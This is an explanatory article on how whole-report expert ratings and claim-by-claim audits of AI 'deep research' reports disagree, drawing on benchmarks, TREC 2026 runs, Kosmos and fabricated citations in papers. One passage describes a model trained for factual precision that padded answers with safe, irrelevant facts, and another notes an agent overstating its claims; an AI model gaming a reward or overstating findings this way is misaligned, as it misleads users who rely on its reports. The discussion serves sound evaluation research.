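# When overall quality ratings and claim-by-claim audits of AI research reports disagree

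## How reports are rated as wholes and how their claims are audited

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a long, cited report on a question. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and other companies offer such agents, usually under the name "deep research". An expert can read one of these reports and rate it as a whole, and a checker can compare its statements with evidence one at a time. The two results often disagree. Experts sometimes rate a report highly even though many of its claims are unsupported or false, and sometimes rate a report poorly even though it is carefully sourced throughout. Which result deserves more trust depends on what the raters and checkers did, and this varies considerably between studies, sometimes even when the procedures share a name.

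### What a research agent produces

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into three stages. The agent first asks the user clarifying questions to turn a loose request into a research task. It then plans searches, opens pages and collects evidence. Finally, it writes up the findings with references. The requests are broad. One test question, about solid-state lithium batteries, covers everything from laboratory problems to the likely date of commercial use. Another is about how the antidepressants sertraline and escitalopram differ and why a doctor would choose one over the other.

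Questions like these have no answer key, and two good reports can share little content. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050 and tests how much the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides the elderly into groups and works out what each group might buy.

The reports are long, but their length varies by agent. In 2025, Fan and colleagues collected 100 reports from each of four commercial agents. Perplexity's averaged about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and Gemini's about 9,200. They also paired every claim with each source it cites, and found an average of 25 pairs in a Perplexity report and 117 in one from Qwen, Alibaba's agent. At five minutes per pair, a checker would need nearly ten hours for an average Qwen report.

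### Rating the whole report

An overall rating is a single judgment of a whole report, given as a score or as a preference for one report over another. Some authors call it a holistic rating.

Scores are the simpler form of whole-report rating. In *Mind2Report* (2026), a study of agents that write commercial reports, three experts scored each report on a five-point scale for quality, reliability, coverage and overall satisfaction, and the researchers averaged their scores. Fan and colleagues score reports from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality, which is scored separately rather than averaged from the other four. Gemini's reports scored between 3.15 and 3.65 on the first four measures but only 2.93 on overall quality, the lowest of the four agents. A language model gave these scores, after the team had tuned its instructions so that its scores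 would match those of three experts on 120 other reports. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model marked Gemini's reports down for their length.

Human raters more often compare two reports than score one on its own. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) explain that comparison is appealing because raters don't need to master precise definitions of each criterion, and because, when there is no single correct answer, picking the better of two reports is easier than placing one on an absolute scale.

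Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) print their full instructions to raters in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. The sixteen raters all had at least a master's degree. In each blind comparison, a rater sees a question and two reports side by side, in random order and with nothing that identifies the agents that wrote them. The rater notes what the question requires, reads each report through, rereads the two against each other, and then must choose one, with no ties allowed. At least three raters judge each pair, and the majority decides.

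Under the instructions, raters consider whether the report answers the user's question, how useful it is to someone with that question, how complete it is, and how coherent it is. When these criteria conflict, raters give priority to them in that order. They should not reward length, formatting or the number of citations. Raters are expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and the organisers flag any judgment that took less than three minutes.

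Accuracy is not one of the four criteria and enters the ratings only indirectly. Under usefulness, raters should credit claims backed by evidence, and they should look at whether citations support the surrounding text instead of counting them. The time allowed leaves little room for these checks. Two reports as long as the average OpenAI report in Fan and colleagues' sample would total some 10,000 words, which takes about forty minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the instructions call for a second reading. Even if Lv and colleagues' reports were much shorter, few raters could have opened many sources.

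Other teams give raters more time or different options. Hwang and colleagues had experts read three reports on a question and award gold, silver and bronze by their own preference, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also judged each report's relevance, coverage and citations separately. Wu and colleagues had raters compare 80 pairs of reports, choosing A, B or a tie for overall quality and for each of five narrower dimensions.

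In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *SciArena*, researchers submitted their own scientific questions to a website and voted between two answers with citations, which are shorter than a full research report. They could choose A, B, a tie or "both bad". The last option matters because the better answer in a pair may still be poor, and it received 587 of the 20,832 votes. Zhao and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. The model gives each system a strength but does not score individual answers. The probability that system A beats system B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their strengths. The fitted strengths are those that best predict the recorded votes.

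### Auditing the claims

In a claim audit, a person or a language model splits a report into checkable statements, checks each against evidence and summarises the results. The choices made at each step change the final figure.

An audit must first define what counts as one claim. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) has a language model extract "atomic" claims, each of which must be a single indivisible fact, keep the meaning it had in the report, be verifiable, and make sense out of context. The first two conditions can conflict. "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 60" should stay in one piece, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a different and stronger claim. Partly to avoid such mistakes, *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) leaves sentences whole and counts a sentence as wrong if any part of it is wrong. The audit excludes opinions, vague speculation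 and rhetoric because no evidence could settle them.

The checker then links each claim to its source. Writers do not repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker who looks only at sentences with a citation marker will miss many sourced claims. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, sort claims into six types and check three of them: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation earlier in the same paragraph, and claims that rely on one in a previous paragraph. In their example, a short passage on solar cells, the first sentence gives a laboratory efficiency above 45% and cites a source. The second attributes the gain to layering different semiconductors and has no citation, so it inherits the first one. A sentence in the following paragraph, about the land that solar farms will save, inherits it too. The final sentence claims that the panels survive a Category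 4 hurricane, and nothing earlier in the text could be its source. The checker must still compare each claim with the citation it inherits, and if the source does not support the claim, the claim counts as unsupported.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues call a sentence supported when sources cover every factual element in it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. They call it contradictory when a reliable source refutes some part and no equally strong evidence supports that part. All other sentences are inconclusive, including those for which the checker finds no evidence either way. When an audit allows only "true" or "false" for such cases, the checker's failure to find evidence affects how accurate the report appears.

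Wu and colleagues ask for two verdicts on each claim. The first is whether the cited source supports the claim, supports part of it, contradicts it, or was not available in enough detail to decide. The second is whether the claim is true, and for this the checker may search for further sources. Those extra sources cannot change the first verdict, and a page that will not open does not count as a contradiction. One case shows why both verdicts are useful. A Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column, gave temperatures for its two stages, and cited a study of a different technology, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. The citation fails, but the checker would need other sources to decide whether the temperatures are right for a spinning cone column.

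The last step is to summarize the verdicts, and here too the same verdicts can give different results. Fan and colleagues score each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, and report both the average score and the share of pairs with full support. OpenAI's agent has the highest share, 71% against 69% for Qwen's, but Qwen's has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.49. These figures imply that about 22% of OpenAI's pairs had no support, against about 14% of Qwen's. Qwen's had more partial support, so which agent has the better sourcing depends on how much partial support should count.

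Few human audits cover a whole report. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a report can hold hundreds of claims and that a single hard one can take hours, so their experts checked a sample of 40 per report, weighted towards important and risky claims. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to pick five to eight claims central to each report. A central claim, in the strict sense, is one whose falsity would change the report's conclusion or a decision based on it. A percentage from a sample of central claims and a percentage from all claims are different measurements, even on the same report. (How often the checkers themselves get a verdict wrong is a further problem, with a section of its own below.)

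### Support, factual accuracy and coverage

Three properties of a report get mixed up in this literature. Support is whether the cited source backs the claim attached to it. Factual accuracy is whether the claim is true, regardless of its citation. Coverage is the share of the points expected in a good answer that the report includes.

Metric names don't reliably show what is being measured. Fan and colleagues call their support scores "factuality". Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues object to equating support with factuality, because a source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and some claims have no citation to check. Two common measures of support are citation precision and citation recall. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by their citations, so a claim without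 a citation lowers recall. Hwang and colleagues use both, along with "answer recall", which measures coverage, not citations.

Unlike the other two, coverage has to be measured against a list from outside the report. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, point out that factuality checks can catch unsupported statements but cannot penalise omissions. A report of only three sentences would pass any claim audit if all three were accurate and supported. They therefore build their lists from linked Wikipedia articles, with 44,102 points for 144 questions, or about 306 per question, and a language model checks which points each report covers. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57.04% on a measure that combines breadth across subtopics with depth within them. Its reports lost points for omitting listed material, not for making false statements. The agent never saw the list,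 and a different list would have produced a different score.

A hypothetical report shows how much the scores can differ. It has 100 checkable claims, 80 of which carry one citation each. The cited sources support 64 of those 80 claims, but 4 of the 64 are false because their sources are wrong. Of the 16 cited claims that their sources don't support, 10 are still true. Of the 20 uncited claims, 15 are true.

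| Claims | Number | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports the claim | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Cited, but the source does not support it | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Uncited | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The citations support 64 of the 80 cited claims, or 80%. This is also the citation precision, because each cited claim has one citation. Citation recall is 64 out of 100, or 64%, and factual accuracy is 85%. The audit alone therefore gives the same report three different but correct scores.

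The scores can also change independently. If the agent deleted its 20 uncited claims, support would stay at 80%, but citation recall would rise from 64% to 80% and accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. The reader would lose 15 true statements, and that loss would show up only in a measure of coverage. Accuracy also depends on whether claims or sentences are counted. Suppose the 100 claims are in 50 sentences of two claims each, with no two false claims in the same sentence. If one false claim makes a whole sentence count as false, 15 of the 50 sentences fail, and the same report's accuracy is 70% instead of 85%.

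### Comparing an audit with a rating

Researchers can compare audit scores with overall ratings on individual reports (report-level agreement, which Hwang and colleagues call instance-level) or on the averages of the systems that wrote them (system-level agreement). The two measures can agree about which system is better but disagree about most of the individual reports. Suppose agents X and Y each answer the same ten questions. Raters prefer X's report on seven of them, and X's report has the higher audit score on seven, so X comes first by either method. But the two sets of seven may have only four questions in common. The rating and the audit would then agree on the better report for only four of the ten questions, fewer than the five expected from coin tosses.

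The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It equals (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.5 means that three pairs in four are in the same order. Real ratings contain ties, for which a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator.

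In Wu and colleagues' comparison of language models as judges, two of the judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked four research agents. Gemini placed LongCat, Meituan's agent, above OpenAI's and Anthropic's, while GPT-5.5 placed it below both. The two rankings therefore disagree on two of the six possible pairs of agents and agree on four, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Moving one agent lowered tau from 1 to 0.33, which is a reason for caution with system-level figures based on only a few systems. Hwang and colleagues compared automated scores with experts' preferences for six systems and found a tau-b of 0.40 at system level and 0.25 at report level.

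Some evaluators combine the scores instead of comparing them. Wu and colleagues compute a weighted sum of responsiveness (30), evidence (30), insight (20) and readability (20). This rule is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another. A report that loses ten points on evidence can make up the loss by gaining fifteen on readability. The alternative is a gate, a minimum that a report must meet before its other qualities count. Lv and colleagues applied one by removing reports with evident factual errors or disorderly citations before rating began. Their preference data therefore cannot show how heavily raters would have marked down reports for such errors.

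## The case for trusting experts' overall judgment

A good research report helps the person who asked for it answer a question. How well it does so depends on whether the material is relevant, which evidence the writer chose, how much space each point gets, whether the reasoning is sound, and what the writer left out. The case for overall ratings is that no single sentence has these qualities, so an expert who reads the whole report can judge them but a checker who takes one claim at a time cannot.

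A report on the question about sertraline and escitalopram could give each drug's chemistry, dose range and approval date, all correct and well sourced, without ever saying when a doctor would choose one over the other. It would get full marks in a claim audit, but a psychiatrist would see within minutes that it had not answered the question.

### What an average over claims leaves out

The simplest audit score is the share of claims that pass. It doesn't depend on the order of the claims, and it gives a well-known fact as much weight as the finding the reader will act on.

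Developers of research systems have treated these qualities as a separate problem for some time. *OpenScholar* (2024), an early system for answering questions from scientific papers, came with automatic checks of its citations. Its developers used five-point scales for relevance, coverage and organisation because they found these aspects "challenging to capture with standard metrics". Human judges also scored overall usefulness. More recently, Han and colleagues found that research agents did particularly badly on scope. The agents' reports often lacked a statement of what they covered, what they excluded and the assumptions behind those limits, an omission that does not make any sentence in a report false.

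The easiest way to get a good audit score is to make trivial claims. *Core* (2024), a paper on measuring factual precision, describes how a report can inflate its share of correct claims by making vague statements that are bound to be true, or by repeating or paraphrasing the safest facts. Suppose 5 of a report's 20 claims are false, giving it a score of 75%. Adding 80 truisms would raise the score to 95%, but the five errors would remain and the useful material would be harder to find. *Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeats. That helps, but the auditor must then decide which claims are informative, and this depends on the question and the reader.

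Training a model to make accurate claims can lead it to give accurate but unhelpful answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with rewards for factual answers. In an early run, they asked it "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States. The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

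Chen and colleagues then measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model they had started from. When they rewarded only precision, the trained model won 43.5% of the comparisons. When they also rewarded the number of correct facts, it won 36.9%. When they rewarded precision and relevance together, it won 54.4%. They measured relevance by having a language model decide whether each answer as a whole was better than the original model's, so the reward that raised the win rate above 50% included an overall judgment. The judge in the comparisons was also a language model, and the last version had been trained to win nearly the same comparison, so its 54.4% is not very surprising. The two results below 50% are more informative, though no expert confirmed them.

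### The study that isn't there

Leaving out important evidence can damage a report more than getting minor details wrong. A report on whether a drug prevents strokes might describe six small trials that found a benefit, quote each correctly, and leave out one large trial that found none. Every claim would pass the audit, but the conclusion would be wrong. A specialist who knows the large trial would reject the report at once.

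Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) examined academic surveys by Google's and OpenAI's research agents. Both agents were below average at identifying the more valuable works in the field, although their rate of misinformation was not especially high. The evaluation covered only a few reports, and both companies have since changed their agents, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is. *ResearchQA* (2025), which is much larger, compares 18 systems using questions and checklists drawn from published survey articles in 75 fields. The highest-ranked system fully addressed 48% of the checklist items on limitations, 49% on comparisons, and fewer than 11% on citations.

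A coverage score catches omissions, as defenders of item-by-item checking fairly point out. But someone has to write the list of points behind the score, and deciding what belongs on it means judging the question as a whole. In *ResearchQA*, the people who wrote the survey articles had in effect already made that judgment. A coverage score is therefore partly an expert's overall judgment, made before the report existed and divided into separate items. This makes the judgment explicit, but a report gets no credit for anything the list's writer did not think of.

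### True statements that tell a false story

A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose it says that a city introduced a congestion charge and that the city's air pollution fell by 12%. Both statements are true, but the pollution fell in the year before the charge began. Readers will assume the charge caused the drop, and a checker who verifies each statement separately will mark both as correct.

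*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called MontageLie, named after the film technique of reordering scenes to change their meaning. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The deceptive version puts the outing with John first, so that Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

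The researchers started with 1,303 human-written recaps of television episodes and summaries of books, which they assumed were correct. The language model GPT-4o mini split each summary into a chronological list of events. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new text in which the events happened in the shuffled order. Each summary was turned into four false versions, ranging from the crudest, with 80–90% of all pairs of events in the wrong order, to the subtlest, with 5–15%. Two annotators checked a sample against the correct summaries. They found that the meaning had changed in 96–100% of the false versions, depending on how heavily the events were shuffled, while the individual events were intact in 98–100%.

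Each evaluator had the full source, such as the episode's transcript, and scored how well a text agreed with it. The measure of success was the chance that an evaluator scored a correct text above a deceptive one, where guessing gives 50%. FactScore, a well-known method that splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one, reached 50.45% with GPT-4o mini as its checker. Three methods that work sentence by sentence reached between 51.62% and 56.63%. GPT-4o mini reached 64.23% when it judged each text as a whole.

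Whole-text judging was clearly better here, but 64% is still poor, and it fell to 58.57% on the subtlest lies. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger model could notice more when judging whole texts. A better checker of isolated facts would not help, because each fact is true.

Checking the relations between facts can help. Zheng and colleagues also built an audit that verifies the events and then compares their order in the text with their order in the source. It reached 65.25%, about level with whole-text judging. So an audit can be extended to a known kind of deception once somebody has worked out which relation to check. Besides misordering events, research reports can mislead by choosing a flattering baseline or by placing two unrelated findings side by side. MontageLie contains stories, not research reports, and its annotators had the correct version in front of them,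 so it does not show that an expert would catch a misleading arrangement without help.

### The RMIT runs at TREC 2026

The best evidence that readers value something an item-level score leaves out comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the 2026 track on retrieval-augmented generation (answering from documents the system has looked up), teams' systems wrote cited reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 requests, using the same collection of more than 550 million documents.

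*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven versions, or "runs", of research agents that the team entered. NIST's assessors compared reports from two of these runs side by side with reports from other entries. One run used GLM-5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The other used OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Sol and cost over five times as much per report. The organisers also measured coverage, using lists of points, some of them marked as vital. A language model decided which points each report fully covered, and partly covered points earned no credit.

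| | Open-weight run | Proprietary run |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 (17 topics): preference rating | 1212.8 | 1062.7 |
| Batch 1: share of all points covered | 0.821 | 0.887 |
| Batch 1: share of vital points covered | 0.853 | 0.892 |
| Batch 2 (25 topics): preference rating | 1049.0 | 1124.7 |
| Batch 2: share of all points covered | 0.605 | 0.702 |
| Batch 2: share of vital points covered | 0.550 | 0.684 |

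In Batch 1, where assessors compared the reports as wholes, they strongly preferred the open-weight run, even though it had covered fewer of the required points. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model. If they follow the scale used in chess, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a gap of 150 points means the open-weight report would win about 70% of direct comparisons. Assessors favoured it on 13 of the 17 topics. Zendel and colleagues found that so large a lead would arise 6 times in 1,000 if chance alone decided which run benefited from the margin on each topic (p = 0.006).

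Topic 68, on school safety, is the starkest example. The proprietary report covered 0.833 of the points, equal to the best result of any team, but it won 6 comparisons, tied 2 and lost 6. The open-weight report covered 0.333 of the points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons.

This divergence is between preference and coverage. Zendel and colleagues give no accuracy result for either run, so it doesn't show that preference and factual accuracy diverge. The track treats coverage and accuracy separately. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the previous year's evaluation compared each sentence with its cited document, apart from any measure of completeness. The little evidence on sourcing in the RMIT case favours the run that assessors preferred. On practice topics, a language model gave the open-weight run 0.667 out of 2 for references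 and citations, and gave two proprietary configurations 0.222 and 0, though the zero is based on only nine checks. The assessors may therefore have preferred the better-sourced reports, in which case a citation audit would have supported their preference.

The coverage gap in Batch 1 was also modest, at roughly one point in fifteen. The result shows that assessors can clearly prefer a report that doesn't have better coverage, but it is weaker evidence that they will knowingly accept large omissions. Topic 68 is the main evidence for that claim.

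Zendel and colleagues looked at readability as a possible explanation. They used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand a text. The open-weight reports averaged grade 15.7 and the proprietary ones 22.2. Sentences averaged 21.8 words in the open-weight reports and 34.9 in the proprietary ones, which accounts for about 5 of the 6.5 grades between them. The open-weight reports were easier to read on all 17 topics and shorter on 15.

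The topic-by-topic figures don't confirm that ease of reading drove the preference. If it had, the open-weight run should have won by the widest margins on the topics where its readability advantage was greatest, but the correlation between margin and advantage was weak (0.27, p = 0.30). The correlation between length and preference was weaker still (−0.15, p = 0.56). With only 17 topics, however, a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to pass the usual test of significance, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The open-weight report was also easier to read on every topic, so the data can't show which report assessors would have preferred if it had been the harder one. Structure, tone or the handling of uncertainty could equally explain the result.

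In Batch 2 the order reversed. The assessors first listed required facts from the documents, then compared the reports, and the proprietary run came out ahead. The lists may have made them more careful, or may have led them to count facts instead of reading, but the data don't firmly support either explanation. The topics were different, and the lead was not statistically significant when tested topic by topic (p = 0.110).

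A software fault also hurt the open-weight run. On topic 65, the model wrote a 922-word draft, and a review step then prompted it to add a citation to the first sentence. The model returned only that 21-word sentence, which the system submitted as the whole report. The report lost all eight comparisons and scored 0 for coverage, while the proprietary run's report scored 1. This topic accounts for 0.04 of the 0.097 gap in Batch 2 coverage.

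Batch 2 also shows how much a coverage score depends on who writes the list. The figures in the table use lists written by people. When software wrote the lists for the same 25 topics, coverage for the same reports dropped from 0.605 to 0.243 in the open-weight run and from 0.702 to 0.560 in the proprietary run, so the gap between the runs more than tripled.

### Accurate reports that experts rate poorly

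If experts weigh qualities that audits miss, some reports should pass a strict accuracy audit and still get low ratings from experts. There appear to be no documented cases of the same reports doing both, apart from Elicit's reports in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, which belong with the evidence on whether raters notice errors. A few other cases come close.

The best-known early audit of AI-written articles graded individual statements, though it is sometimes read as a judgment of the articles' overall quality. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used their agent PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopaedia articles about human genes, each of which already had a Wikipedia article. Four experts graded 375 statements from the two sets without knowing which set each came from. Sources supported 86.1% of the cited statements in the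 AI articles and 71.2% of those in Wikipedia. Citations were missing from 3.5% of the AI statements and 13.6% of the Wikipedia statements.

The experts saw shuffled statements, never whole articles, and nobody asked them which article they preferred, so the comparison doesn't measure overall quality. When Skarlinski and colleagues sorted the failures by type, they put one statement in the category for true but pedantic or unnecessary statements. They sorted only statements that the experts had already marked as unsupported, so this count doesn't show how much unnecessary material the articles contained. Bayer (2024), in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)" than human Wikipedia editors*, adds that the grading was more lenient than Wikipedia's own rules. Graders could pass a statement that its source did not contain if a biology undergraduate would know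 it.

A closer candidate, from the same TREC track as the RMIT runs, is the system that Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) describe in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*. They built it around its citations. It extracts single claims from the documents, each tied to its source, turns every claim into a sentence of 12 to 28 words, and places the sentences in the order it selected them. On practice topics its citation precision was 0.926, counting partial support as half. Assessors rated it 975 in Batch 1 and 940 in Batch 2, below both RMIT runs each time. Irankhah and colleagues say the method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis, which they blame on the lack of a plan for the whole answer.

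The system's reports were poorly organised, and they also left out many required points. They covered 0.593 of these points in Batch 1 and 0.481 in Batch 2, compared with 0.733 and 0.556 for the median entries. Assessors may have marked them down for these omissions as well. The precision figure comes from a language model's judgments on other topics, and it measures support, not factual accuracy.

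The system's precision was 0.725 before the last step, in which a language model checked each citation and deleted those that gave no support. This raised precision to 0.926 without changing the sentences themselves, and about a quarter of the sentences in the submitted reports ended up with no citation. Citation recall, which counts uncited sentences as failures, remained at 0.731. Removing bad references helps readers somewhat, but the statements that relied on them are no better supported than before.

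*OpenScholar* provides a weaker example. On questions from several sciences, its smallest version scored 42.8 on a citation measure that combines precision and recall, while a plain model with the same search results scored 25.3. The smallest version scored slightly lower for content and organisation, 4.12 out of 5 against 4.22, but a language model gave those scores and the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

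The count of zero is less damaging than it sounds, because few teams have both audited and rated the same reports. But it means that this half of the case rests mostly on reasoning about what audits leave out and on results about coverage and training. Experts' ratings of accurate reports have contributed very little so far.

### Whether preference rewards easy reading

Overall ratings may reflect a preference for whatever is pleasant to read. The RMIT result raises this concern because the preferred reports had much shorter sentences, and on topic 68 assessors repeatedly chose a report that covered a third of the required points over other reports. Either the list for that topic omitted what mattered to them or they were swayed by smooth writing, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

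Ease of reading is a real merit in a report. Sentences that average 35 words take longer to read and make it easier to misunderstand a finding or overlook a caveat. A doctor with ten minutes may get more from a report with eight clearly organized points than from one with ten poorly organized points. Raters who take readability into account are judging the report by its purpose. Their preference becomes a bias when they let style make up for missing content that the reader needed. One safeguard is Lv and colleagues' rule against rewarding length and formatting. Another possible safeguard is asking raters to list the essential facts before they compare reports, as in Batch 2, though nobody has yet tested this on the same reports with and without the list.

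Item-level scores also have stylistic biases. Zendel and colleagues found that longer reports tended to cover more points, with an average within-topic correlation of 0.42 in Batch 1 and 0.72 under the software-written lists in Batch 2. This doesn't prove that length raised the scores, but coverage scores don't penalize padding, while human readers usually do. Switching from ratings to coverage scores may just replace a preference for short sentences with one for long reports.

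A more serious limit is that many human ratings do not come from experts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) cites a survey of human evaluations of machine-written text in which only 28% of the studies used domain experts. NIST's assessors are experienced at judging search results, but they were not necessarily specialists in school safety or hiring law. The argument about the missing trial works only if the rater knows that the trial exists. A general reader may still judge relevance, order and clarity well, but has little advantage over a checklist in noticing omissions and may also miss false claims.

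## The case for checking every claim

People ask for a research report so that they don't have to read the sources. They can judge from the text alone whether it is clear, relevant and well argued, but not whether a cited study contains the figure that the agent attributes to it. Opening every source to find out would use up the time the report was meant to save. The case for claim audits is that readers rely heavily on claims they haven't checked against the sources, so someone has to check them on the readers' behalf.

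Forty pages of precise figures and tidy references used to take a human author weeks of work, so polish was some evidence that the author had read the sources, and readers could partly rely on it instead of checking. A language model can produce the same pages in minutes, even if the sources don't exist or don't say what it attributes to them, so polish is now weak evidence of care.

A decision may also depend on only one or two claims. If a report comparing two drugs is right about their chemistry and price but wrong about which is safe for patients with heart disease, its other merits won't help those patients. The argument for checking every claim is that nobody knows beforehand which one is wrong. If one of a report's 200 claims is false, a checker who draws 40 at random has an 80% chance of missing it. Weighting the sample towards important and risky claims, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues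 did, only helps if the false claim looks important or risky.

Defenders of checking every claim need examples of reports that impressed people and then failed an audit. Several exist, but in most of them the favourable judgment was weaker than an expert rating.

### Kosmos: praise from collaborators, errors in one statement in five

Kosmos is an agent that takes a dataset and a research goal, alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, and then writes scientific reports. Every statement in the reports cites either a paper or the code behind it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) includes both praise for the agent and an audit of its statements. Edison Scientific, which develops Kosmos, led the work.

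The praise came from academic groups that worked with the company. Their seven estimates of how long the findings of one full run would have taken them averaged 6.14 months. They also described the valuable findings as moderately to completely novel, with moderate to deep reasoning. The questionnaire included instructions to count the findings they considered valuable and to imagine that their lab had received the data on 1 January, but no question about whether the findings were correct. Several of these collaborators supplied datasets and are co-authors of the paper, so they were not disinterested raters.

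The team audited 102 statements from three reports by asking expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists could read the report but not the code or papers it cited. They reran analyses themselves, searched the literature, or, for interpretations, judged whether the inference was reasonable. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
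|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Such errors can be impossible to detect from a statement's wording alone. For example, Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between a group of membrane fats and the molecule carnosine in one group of mice. The scientist who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice.

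Interpretations did worst, and a report's conclusions are usually interpretations. Suppose a conclusion depends on one data analysis, one literature claim and one inference, and that errors in them are independent. At the rates above, all three would be right 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). The 57.9% rate for interpretations is based on just 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. It also measures something different from the other two rates, because the scientists were told to take the surrounding context as correct and so judged each interpretation's logic, not the facts it relied on.

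The collaborators may still have been right, despite the audit. From the same mouse data, Kosmos identified nucleotide metabolism as the main change in cooled brains. Human researchers had reached the same conclusion in work that was unpublished at the time, and the two sets of estimates for the top 15 metabolites were almost identical. A run can evidently produce a correct main finding along with a number of false details. Mitchener and colleagues accept this. They say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, but that it is valuable because it turns up true and interesting findings, even if it is not always correct.

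That trade-off is reasonable for a laboratory that will test each finding before relying on it, but poor for a reader who plans to act on the report as it stands. Kosmos makes an average of 25 claims for each discovery it describes, according to Mitchener and colleagues, and at the measured error rate about five of them would be wrong. The paper doesn't give collaborators' ratings for the three audited reports separately, so we can't tell whether they valued the less accurate reports less.

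### Fabricated references in papers that passed peer review

Peer reviewers are closer to impartial raters. They know the field, usually have no stake in the paper, and give it a score. In late 2025 and early 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, searched for fabricated references in papers that such reviewers had scored or accepted. People had submitted these papers as their own, in many cases probably with AI help, so they are only indirect evidence about research agents.

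The first search covered 300 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, lists 50 that each contain at least one false reference. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and GPTZero pointed out that some had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

Its own table makes this much less striking. Only two of the 50 papers averaged 8, two more averaged 6, and most averaged 4 or less. In both papers that averaged 8, the false reference names a real work. One gives the correct title of a paper on image segmentation but lists entirely wrong authors. The other cites a well-known language-model test, gets the first three authors right and adds seven people who didn't work on it. A reader could find either source from its title in seconds. So the ICLR search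 mostly found false references in papers that reviewers already disliked, which suggests that carelessness with references and poor work often go together.

ICLR's programme chairs later ran their own check and confirmed that many submissions cited nonexistent documents or got the details of real ones badly wrong. Their software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed case. In total, they rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) without a full decision, for violations of all kinds. If GPTZero's rate of one in six applied to all submissions, more than 3,000 would have false references. Authors withdrew another 5,042 submissions, which may account for part of the gap, and the 300 papers that GPTZero scanned may have been worse than average.

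The second search is better evidence, because the papers had been accepted. The 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) accepted about a quarter of its submissions. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers and published 100 false references from about 50 of them, or roughly 1% of the papers scanned. One paper, on estimating the uncertainty of language models, had 13 false references. Some should have been obvious, such as one that listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another that listed "Firstname Lastname and Others".

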